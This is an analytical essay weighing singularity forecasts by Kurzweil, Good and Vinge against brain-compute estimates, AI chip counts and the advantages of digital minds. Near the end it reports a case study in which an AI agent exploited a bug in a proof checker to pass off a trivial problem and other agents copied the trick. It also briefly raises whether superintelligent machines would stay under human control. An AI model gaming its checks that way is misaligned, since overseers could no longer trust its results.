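# Would a technological singularity this century make non-biological intelligence far exceed biological intelligence?

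## What the forecast says and who made it

A technological singularity is a period in which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. Several writers have forecast one for the twenty-first century. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, who expects machines eventually to do almost all of our civilisation's thinking. His forecast compares biological and non-biological intelligence. Biological intelligence is the thinking that living brains do, and it refers to all human brains combined unless a single brain is specified. Non-biological intelligence is the thinking that machines do, which includes today's AI systems and would include digital copies of brains if anyone made them.

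### Kurzweil's forecast

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and the questions and answers he published with it, Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045. He wrote that the non-biological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In the book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), he predicted that by the end of the century the non-biological part of our intelligence would be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence, a factor of at least 10²⁴.

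It is not quite clear whether that second figure compares machines with one brain or with all human brains combined, but the latter fits the arithmetic better. Going from 10⁹ in 2045 to 10²⁴ in 2100 takes about fifty doublings in fifty-five years, close to the one doubling a year that Kurzweil gives for information technology. If he meant a single brain, the doublings would have to slow to roughly one every three years, which does not fit well with his claim that growth keeps speeding up. "Powerful" here means calculations per second, and he uses an estimate of about 10¹⁶ for one brain. He concedes that computing capacity alone does not determine intelligence, and calls it an enabling factor.

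Kurzweil bases the numbers on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The law holds that evolution speeds up because each stage builds the tools for the next, and that technology continues biological evolution by faster means. He claims that the rate of "paradigm shift", meaning how quickly people replace one fundamental technical approach with another, doubles every decade. He also claims that the power of information technology doubles about every year, and that this growth rate itself rises because a technology that gets cheaper attracts more money for improving it.

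He uses the slower rate to claim that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. If ten successive decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that pace, the total is 20,460 years. A smooth curve with the same doubling time gives nearer 15,000. The difference hardly matters because he claims only the order of magnitude, but the claim does depend on the doubling continuing for a hundred years.

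Kurzweil forecasts growth that stays finite but looks vertical to people without enhancement. In a mathematical singularity, by contrast, a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. He expects his law of accelerating returns to hold until machines use the matter and energy in our vicinity for computation about as well as physics allows. After that, he says, intelligence can grow only by spreading outward into space.

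His later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), shifts the core of the definition to a merger, in which people expand their intelligence "millions-fold" by joining their minds to an AI that can redesign itself. *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review in Nautilus, reports that he now dates this to some time in the 2040s, though The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes him as still writing "by 2045". A millionfold increase is a weaker claim than his 2005 forecast. If every living person's mind grew by that factor, non-biological thinking would total about a million times the biological, a thousandth of what he had forecast in 2005 for the same year. The phrase "many millions" in The New Republic's quotation narrows the gap somewhat.

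Kurzweil expects nearly all of the civilisation's intelligence to be non-biological, but he still calls it human because he expects people to merge with machines. He counts the machine part of an enhanced person as non-biological. In a 2009 Big Think interview, *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he spoke of a single "human machine civilization" and denied that intelligent machines would resemble an alien invasion. Someone who expects AI systems to develop separately from people could accept all of his figures but disagree that the civilisation would be human.

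### The earlier arguments of Good and Vinge

The idea that machines would overtake their makers predates Kurzweil. In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing thought that machines, once they began to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writings. Turing's remark lacks a mechanism, which the statistician I. J. Good supplied. In an early sketch, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers would scale it up to the level of a baby and then of a "baby Newton", teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected an explosive development in science to follow.

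Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

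In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out a step that Good covers only briefly. He argues that a machine better than people at designing machines can produce one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed that machine, it can produce one more intelligent than itself, and by the same reasoning its successor can do so again.

Good's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Suppose each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the one before. Every machine is then better than the last, but their abilities approach a limit. Each improvement might also take ten years. Good's argument gives no evidence about how hard successive improvements are, which we would need to conclude that machines will become far better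 soon.

The argument also doesn't include a date. Chalmers splits it into three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will soon be extended beyond the most intelligent human, and that system will soon be amplified into something far greater. He allows "centuries" for the first and "decades" for each of the other two, which he considers conservative. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still doubt that any of this will happen before 2100. The "this century" date comes from extrapolated trends. Good guessed that someone was more likely than not to build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

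Good treated greater intelligence and human control as separate matters from the start. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough" to explain to them how they could control it. Scientific American prints this fuller wording in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, but later writers, including Kurzweil and Chalmers, often leave out the condition.

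The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its present name, first in a short 1983 article and then in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. If the biological route succeeded first, biological intelligence would be ahead when the singularity began, so a singularity in Vinge's sense does not by definition put machines ahead. Vinge thought that raising human intelligence with computers was probably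 easier than building AI from nothing.

Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design work. People would own very powerful machines and would probably remember the time as a golden age, but they would see no further progress. Computing per dollar, at least, did not level off. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the AI company Google DeepMind, puts its growth at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. This rules out one way Vinge could have been wrong, but it does not show that he was right, because a hardware trend can continue for decades without any machine redesigning itself.

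### Three ideas that share one word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several different claims. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three of them and described a modest and a strong version of each.

| Idea | Modest version | Strong version | Main advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change comes faster than intuition suggests | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
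| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | The loop runs away and reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits | Good |

The modest versions support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Someone might extend today's curve of computing power past the first smarter-than-human AI to predict its value in 2099. If the event horizon claim is true, this requires predicting what a mind smarter than their own will do, and under an intelligence explosion the prediction would be too low because progress would have outpaced the curve.

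Kurzweil's end-of-century figure is an extrapolation of this kind. He also writes about self-improving machines, and places the singularity at the moment when their redesign cycle becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. But in his account the cycle only keeps an existing trend going. Critics had objected that the acceleration must stop once people can't follow it, and Kurzweil replies in *The Six Epochs* that machines will take over the work. In Good's argument, the cycle itself causes the runaway, and no earlier trend is needed. Kurzweil also borrows the idea of a horizon, comparing the singularity to a black hole, but he thinks people can reason about life after it, just as physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

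So evidence for one idea is often weak evidence for another. Sixty years of cheaper computing is evidence for accelerating change, but only weak evidence that an AI system can make its successor much better, which is the central claim of Good's argument.

### What "far exceed" means

The claim that machines will far exceed people can mean that a single machine outperforms any person, as in Good's definition. It can instead mean that all machines together do more thinking than all people together, as in Kurzweil's figures. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also use the second meaning when they define an intelligence explosion as ending in systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

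Either can be true without the other. A laboratory might build one machine that beats every human scientist but costs so much to run that only a dozen copies exist. Eight billion people would still do most of the world's thinking. A huge number of dull machines could also perform more calculations than all brains combined and never produce a new idea. Vinge drew a similar distinction between "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind run very fast, and a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. Counting hardware can settle only the reading about totals, and only if machine calculations and brain calculations produce comparable amounts of thought.

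In current definitions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks, and a superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts at almost every mental task. Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. The superintelligence must reliably do better in a tenth of that time or less. Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to outperform individuals, so it might not qualify. Compute is the computing capacity that all such systems run on. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps, either as a rate per second (FLOP/s) or as a total (FLOP).

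### The chain of steps

With the terms fixed, the forecast comes apart into five claims:

1. Machines reach the human level, which is to say AGI.
2. Machines speed up their own improvement.
3. Non-biological intelligence far exceeds that of all brains together.
4. Civilisation becomes mostly non-biological.
5. The resources it runs short of change, from those that feed people to those that power, cool and build machines.

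Self-improvement can begin before AGI arrives, since a system that is worse than people at most things may still help with parts of AI research. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AI systems that create or select training data for the next generation, and think this is plausibly happening already. But a full runaway like the one Good described requires machines that can do the whole job of designing their successors.

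Machines would need AGI to exceed all brains in total, but they could do so without an intelligence explosion. Once a machine can do what a typical person does, people could in principle keep building more of them at an ordinary pace until the machines do more thinking than people do. An explosion would mainly affect when machines pull ahead and by how much. Without one, a factor of two or ten by 2100 is much easier to defend than 10²⁴.

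Whether civilisation then becomes mostly non-biological depends on what one counts. It does if the measure is the volume of thinking, because machines would do most of it. If what counts is who decides, owns and governs, machines would also have to gain control, and the forecasters disagree about whether they will. Kurzweil expects machines that seem to ordinary people like devoted servants. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

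The change in scarce resources requires only a great deal of machine thinking, whoever controls it, because a data centre draws the same power whether a person or a program owns it. This last claim also matters for the earlier ones, because a shortage of energy or hardware could stop the growth of machine intelligence well before it reaches Kurzweil's figures. All of these claims assume that nothing intervenes from outside. Chalmers calls such interventions "defeaters" and lists disasters, a lack of inclination to continue, and deliberate prevention.

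## Comparing the capacity of all brains with that of all machines

Kurzweil's figures compare total biological intelligence with total non-biological intelligence, so they can be tested by counting hardware, at least for computing capacity. The test requires an estimate of one brain's computing capacity, a count of the world's machines, and the rate at which that count is growing.

### Kurzweil's calculation

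In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil multiplies his estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain by ten billion brains to get 10²⁶ for the human race. There are about eight billion people, but the difference matters little in such a rough estimate.

Kurzweil estimates the capacity added by machines each year by multiplying annual spending on computing by the computing power each dollar buys. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the steps. He expects spending to reach $1 trillion a year by 2030, and $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, each year's new machines would add about 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living people have. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The same annual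 spending would then add 10³⁵, a billion times the human total, which is the basis for the 2045 date.

The date of the singularity therefore depends on how large a lead Kurzweil requires machines to have. He expects machines to match the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, but he doesn't call that a singularity because he thinks the change won't yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold lead should be disruptive when equal capacity is not. It also notes that he compares one year's production of hardware with all existing brains, though this makes little difference if machines last only a few years.

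His price forecasts have proved too optimistic. In the appendix, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing around 2023, and in a Computerwoche timeline of his forecasts it does so in 2020. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This measure multiplies each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so dividing by 8 gives operations on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that many AI systems now use. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 1/57 of Kurzweil's figure for a brain. Google's TPU v6e, the best value in the data, fell short by a factor of 22, though Epoch prices it at what Google pays its suppliers. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two, while including servers and buildings, which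 these prices leave out, would widen it.

Performance per dollar has also grown more slowly than the yearly doubling he assumes. Epoch finds that for AI chips it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, or grown 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At 49%, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain in about 2036 and that of the whole human race in the 2090s. He predicts the latter for the mid-2040s.

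Growth in spending has partly made up for this. Epoch's quarterly figures for spending on AI chips add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. As a result, the total capacity of machines has grown much faster than it would have from changes in price alone.

### How much compute matches a brain

Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is one of many estimates. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does.

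Carlsmith puts most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. Each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and a model might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce its effect. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. He finds it plausible that computing power in this range is enough, although some of the experts were more sceptical.

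Another approach starts from a part of the brain whose function machines can already approximate, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales up the compute those machines use to the size of the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this approach less because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, this is also an upper bound on the brain's FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain probably takes fewer FLOP/s than this, but he does not consider the argument conclusive. He only sketches his fourth method, which works from the amount of information that travels around the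 brain.

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match a brain. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10%. These are estimates of how much would be enough, and a better design than the brain's might need less. Carlsmith also warns that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is ten times Carlsmith's central figure but well within the range Carlsmith considers plausible.

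### The world's stock of AI chips

The most complete public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, which combines company reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into "H100-equivalents". The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By January 2026, the world's total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

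To compare this with brains, we need to convert it to FLOP/s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about AI's near future, lists the H100 at about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives close to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 has about the raw capacity of one brain, and the January stock had the capacity of 15 million brains, or 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Epoch counts 8-bit operations, which would double the total.

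The count overstates working capacity in some ways and understates it in others. It includes delivered chips whether or not they have been switched on and assumes they run at peak speed, but it omits several smaller makers and all ordinary computers and phones. Most of Epoch's intervals for individual estimates span about a factor of two. The January figure was probably also low, because Epoch's later figures on spending and performance imply that buyers added about 15 million H100-equivalents in 2025 alone, which would put the stock at the end of that year above 20 million.

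Estimates of how fast AI computing capacity is growing vary with the period measured. Epoch AI gives 3.3 times a year since 2022 for all the chip designers it tracks, while computing power from Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. As of late 2026, Epoch's page *AI chips* put growth over the latest measured year at 2.6 times. The rate has fallen because growth in the capacity sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

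*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports similar growth in the performance of the leading AI supercomputers. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 each year because the number of chips companies used and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, and power needs doubled. In multiplicative terms, faster chips account for only about half of the performance growth, and buying more chips accounts for the rest.

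### Years to parity

Parity is the point where the machines' total capacity equals that of all brains. If growth is steady, the time until then is:

**years to parity = ln(people × FLOP/s per brain ÷ installed FLOP/s) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, eight billion people have a combined capacity of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. This is 533 times the installed machine capacity of 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. If machine capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would close that gap in 6.6 years (ln 533 / ln 2.6) from January 2026, or around the middle of 2032.

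The table shows the same calculation for other estimates of brain capacity and for slower growth. Growth of 1.5 times a year is roughly what better chips would bring if spending stayed flat.

| FLOP/s per brain | 2.6 times a year | 1.5 times a year | 1.2 times a year | 1.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low) | 1.8 years (2027) | 4 years (2030) | 9 years (2035) | 18 years (2043) |
| 10¹⁵ (central) | 6.6 years (2032) | 15 years (2041) | 34 years (2060) | 66 years (2091) |
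| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 9 years (2035) | 21 years (2047) | 47 years (2073) | 90 years (2116) |
| 10¹⁷ (high) | 11 years (2037) | 27 years (2052) | 60 years (2085) | 114 years (2140) |
| 10²¹ (Carlsmith: under 10% likely to need more) | 21 years (2047) | 50 years (2075) | 110 years (2136) | 211 years (2236) |

In the first column, the low and high brain estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, but their parity dates differ by only ten years. The date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so each tenfold increase in the estimate adds a fixed delay of ln 10 divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. This delay is 2.4 years when capacity grows 2.6 times a year and 24 years when it grows 1.1 times a year, which puts the low and high dates almost a century apart. Errors in the chip count have the same kind of effect. Starting from 22 million H100-equivalents instead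 of 15 million brings parity forward by about five months at the fastest growth rate and by four years at the slowest.

Kurzweil's own brain estimate gives parity in about 2035, only slightly later than his early 2030s, although his prices were far off.

The growth assumed in the fast column can't continue indefinitely, because somebody has to pay for the chips. At late 2025 prices, enough chips to match all brains at the central estimate would cost about $91 trillion, most of a year's world economic output. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the cost would fall to about $7 trillion by the middle of 2032, which is an enormous investment but an imaginable one. For the high estimate, the cost in 2037 would still be close to $100 trillion. Growth would almost certainly have slowed before then, so the 2037 date is not a serious forecast.

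In a more realistic case, the stock multiplies by 2.6 each year until January 2031 and then grows by 10% a year. Parity still comes in 2027 with the low brain estimate, but in 2046 with the central one and 2095 with the high one. Whether the brain estimate matters thus depends on whether fast growth lasts until machines reach parity.

Parity also might never arrive. If spending and chip performance both stopped growing, the stock would level off once old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. Buying 15 million H100-equivalents a year and keeping each for five years would give a stock of 75 million, less than 1% of what the central estimate requires. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its count, which makes little difference while most of the stock is new but would overstate the stock if growth stopped.

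### Adding better algorithms

So far, the comparison has counted a FLOP the same in every year. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying compute by the gain from better algorithms.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware improvements multiply computing per dollar by 1.5, investment in hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms add a factor of 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10¹⁰. For each copy of an AI system that can run today, 10 billion could then run, which is more than the number of people.

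The arithmetic is correct, and the hardware factor is close to Epoch's 49% a year for AI chips. Investment growth is less steady. By Epoch's figures, spending on AI chips grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 but only 1.6 in 2025. It also can't grow by a factor of 2.5 every year for a decade, because that would multiply spending by about 9,500. The $196 billion spent in 2025 would become nearly $1,900 trillion a year, about sixteen times the current output of the world economy. The 10¹⁰ figure therefore illustrates compounding but isn't a realistic ten-year forecast.

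The algorithmic factor is also uncertain. Researchers measure it by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. A more recent estimate for modern systems, which Genewein and colleagues also cite, is a factor of about 6 each year. The prices that AI companies charge for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 each year depending on the study, but part of that drop comes from competition between companies.

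Small differences in these factors become very large over a decade. Using Epoch's measured hardware growth of 2.6 times a year with an algorithmic factor of 3 gives about 8 × 10⁸. Keeping the original hardware and investment factors but using 6 for algorithms gives about 3 × 10¹³, around 40,000 times as much. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the uncertainties compound and that the true rate could be much larger or smaller than theirs.

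They also give an estimate for readers who doubt that investment can keep growing. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed task by a factor of at least 4 each year, or about a million in a decade. An AI workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost a little under $1,000. This estimate is easier to defend. If yearly spending also rose from $196 billion to about $2 trillion, the total gain would be a factor of 10⁷. The saving applies to work that today's systems can already do. The authors point out that more advanced systems may each need much more compute.

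The growth rate of effective compute, 10 times a year, doesn't belong in the parity formula, because the formula equates an H100 with a brain by assuming that the H100 already runs software as efficient as the brain's. Using that rate would bring the central date forward to 2028. But if today's software needs a thousand times more compute than a brain for the same work, algorithms that become 3 times more efficient each year would take more than six years to make the assumption true. Effective compute measures progress relative to today's AI, and nobody has established how today's AI compares with a brain.

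### Capacity is not intelligence

The main objection to this comparison is that a computer with a brain's capacity doesn't think like a brain unless it has the right software. Carlsmith gives the example of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which in 2020 could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 400 times his central estimate for one brain. Nobody had the software to make it do the work of 400 people.

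The chip count supports the objection too. If 10¹³ FLOP/s were enough to match a brain, the chips of January 2026 would have had the capacity of 1.5 billion people, almost a fifth of humankind. But AI systems were not doing a fifth of the world's thinking. Either the 10¹³ estimate is too low, or the software used the hardware much less efficiently than a brain would, or many of the chips were being used for something else.

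FLOP/s also leave out other things a computer needs, such as memory and fast connections, so they can overstate what a machine can do. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. FLOP/s can also understate growth in what machines can do. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in the year when raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

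Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone is not enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and argued that it would arrive in time because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts replies that he never converts this progress into years or compares it with progress in hardware, so he gives no reason to expect the software and hardware to arrive together. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disagreed with him about how fast understanding of the brain would grow.

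The AI systems of the 2020s came mostly from training, so hardware matters more than the objection implies. Training adjusts a program over a huge number of examples or attempts until it performs well. Carlsmith describes this as turning computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write. Training can take far more computation than running the finished program. ResNet-152, a program that recognises images, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself in training. More hardware therefore lets people search for better programs as well as run more copies of the ones they have.

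This answers only part of the objection. Training needs data as well as compute, and nobody can predict which abilities a given amount of training will produce. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. If effective compute must be multiplied by the same factor for each equal gain in ability, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in ability. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They leave open where the truth lies between these extremes. A date for parity is therefore best read as the time when hardware stops being the reason machines do less thinking than people.

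### What steady growth can do alone

The parity calculation assumes only that people keep buying chips and engineers keep improving them, not that AI improves itself. To match all brains by 2100, the stock of computing capacity would need to grow about 2% a year for the low estimate, 9% for the central one and 16% for the high one. Even 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain would require only 31% a year. All of these rates are below the long-run growth in computing per dollar, so machine capacity could pass that of all brains this century without an intelligence explosion, even if progress slowed considerably.

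Kurzweil's larger forecast, a factor of 10²⁴ over all human brains, implies about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second in 2100. To reach that from the stock of January 2026, capacity would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year for 74 years, so the current boom would have to last until the end of the century. If capacity multiplied by 1.5 every year instead, it would reach about 10³⁵ calculations per second in 2100, the figure he expected in 2045.

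## What digital minds can do that brains cannot, and the reverse

An AI system is a program and a set of stored numbers, so its owners can copy it, pause it or move it to a faster computer. They could not do this with a brain, even one with the same computing capacity. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, freedom to move between computers, exact copying, and pooling of experience. They argue that the gap will widen as compute grows, because more compute makes AI systems faster or more numerous but only gives people better tools.

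### Speed and memory

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and give out information at only about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The estimate counts the outcomes a person could have chosen between and ignores variations that make no difference, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first spends about 5.5 seconds memorising which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements the cube is in. Picking one arrangement out of that many takes 65 bits, so the champion absorbs about 12 bits per second.

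| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figures for language depend on how predictable one assumes it is, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that researchers dispute the round figure of 10. But even the highest rates in the table are very low for a computer.

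In August 2026, the chip maker Cerebras (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol could produce up to 750 tokens per second on its hardware. A token is a word or part of a word and averages about three quarters of an English word, so the model can write about 34,000 words a minute, roughly 200 times the recommended pace for a spoken presentation. That is around 2,800 bits per second by the method Zheng and Meister use for typing. The 750-token rate is the manufacturer's own maximum, and models spend many of their tokens on intermediate reasoning, so finished answers arrive more slowly.

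The gap in input is even larger. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who reads two books a week for 70 years reads 7,280 books. Genewein and colleagues point out that current language models can take in several books in seconds. At one book per second, a model would read all 7,280 in about two hours.

Internal speed is harder to compare. A neuron in the brain's cortex fires a few times a second on average, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 120 metres per second, compared with about 200 million in an optical cable. These ratios don't show how much faster machines think, because a brain's neurons work in parallel and a chip needs many ticks for each token. The 200-fold lead in writing speed is a better guide to current systems. In one 2026 case that Genewein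 and colleagues cite, AI ported a program of 500,000 lines between programming languages in under two weeks. A programmer translating 500 lines a day would need about four years.

Brains have little room to catch up with digital minds in speed or size. Evolution made mammal brains several thousand times larger without making them faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes how the brain's main rhythms keep similar frequencies in species with very different brain sizes. One suggested reason is that muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so the brain has to send commands to the muscles at similar intervals. Signals also have farther to travel in a larger brain, and the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head.

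Working memory is what a mind can hold and use at one time. The psychologist George Miller put the human limit at about seven items in 1956, though an expert can pack more into each item. By 2024, some language models accepted a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. However, they don't reliably use all of that text, and Genewein and colleagues still list very long inputs among the weaknesses of today's models.

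The brain may have at least as much long-term storage as a digital mind. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an upper bound of some 60 terabytes, based on about 10¹⁴ synapses storing around 5 bits each. But at 10 bits per second, 70 years of continuous learning would supply less than 3 gigabytes. If both figures are roughly right, people are limited by how fast they can learn rather than how much they can store.

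### Copying and pooling what has been learned

Suppose a mental skill, such as diagnosing rare diseases, takes a person ten years to learn. With enough teachers, a million people can learn it in ten years, which takes ten million person-years of study. If the world starts with only one expert, and each expert can train ten students at a time, it takes sixty years to reach a million. If careers last forty years, 25,000 experts retire every year, so 250,000 people must always be in training to keep a million at work.

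Now suppose an AI system has learned the same skill, and the first training run also took ten years. If the model consists of a trillion one-byte numbers, its file is one terabyte. *The AI Moment*, teaching material by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, puts the speed of a wired network at about a billion bits per second, so sending the file takes a little over two hours. If every computer that receives the model passes it on, the number of copies doubles every two hours or so, and twenty doublings produce a million copies in under two days.

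The copies also need hardware. If each occupied one H100 chip, a million copies would take up about a fifteenth of the world's AI chips as of January 2026, and their chips would cost around $11 billion at late 2025 prices. Copying is therefore limited by the supply of machines rather than trained people, and that supply can be increased much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that increasing the number of artificial researchers twentyfold would take hours if their owners reassigned existing computers, or weeks if they installed new ones.

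The example assumes that a machine can learn the skill and that the skill doesn't depend on a particular body. A million identical copies would also share every blind spot, whereas doctors make different mistakes and can correct one another. Human groups owe much of their collective intelligence to this diversity. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical models can match human groups.

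A digital system can be moved to another computer by copying it. OpenAI could offer a faster GPT‑5.6 Sol by running it on Cerebras hardware, but nobody can move a person's mind to faster neurons. A stored copy also survives if the computer running the system fails, while much of what a person knows is lost when they die.

Copies of a digital system can also share what each one learns. If a million copies each work for one hour, together they gain 114 years of experience. Developers can save records of this work and train a later model on them. If the copies are identical, developers can instead calculate how each copy's experience would change its stored numbers, average those changes, and apply the result to every copy. People have to put their experience into words, which leaves much of it out, and pass it on at tens of bits per second.

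The total overstates the benefit because much of the experience would be repetitive. A record of what an expert did may also leave out what the expert knew at the time, and Genewein and colleagues warn that such records may not be enough for learning to make decisions. Pooling also spreads bad habits. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Many agents quickly adopted the trick, although others reported the cheating and organised a boycott.

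### What brains still do better

Brains use much less power than AI chips. The AI chips of January 2026 drew at least 670 watts per H100-equivalent, while a brain uses 20 watts. If one H100 has the capacity of one brain, the brain needs less than a thirtieth of the power. This may be partly because brains compute with continuous physical quantities, which can in principle take less energy than digital arithmetic.

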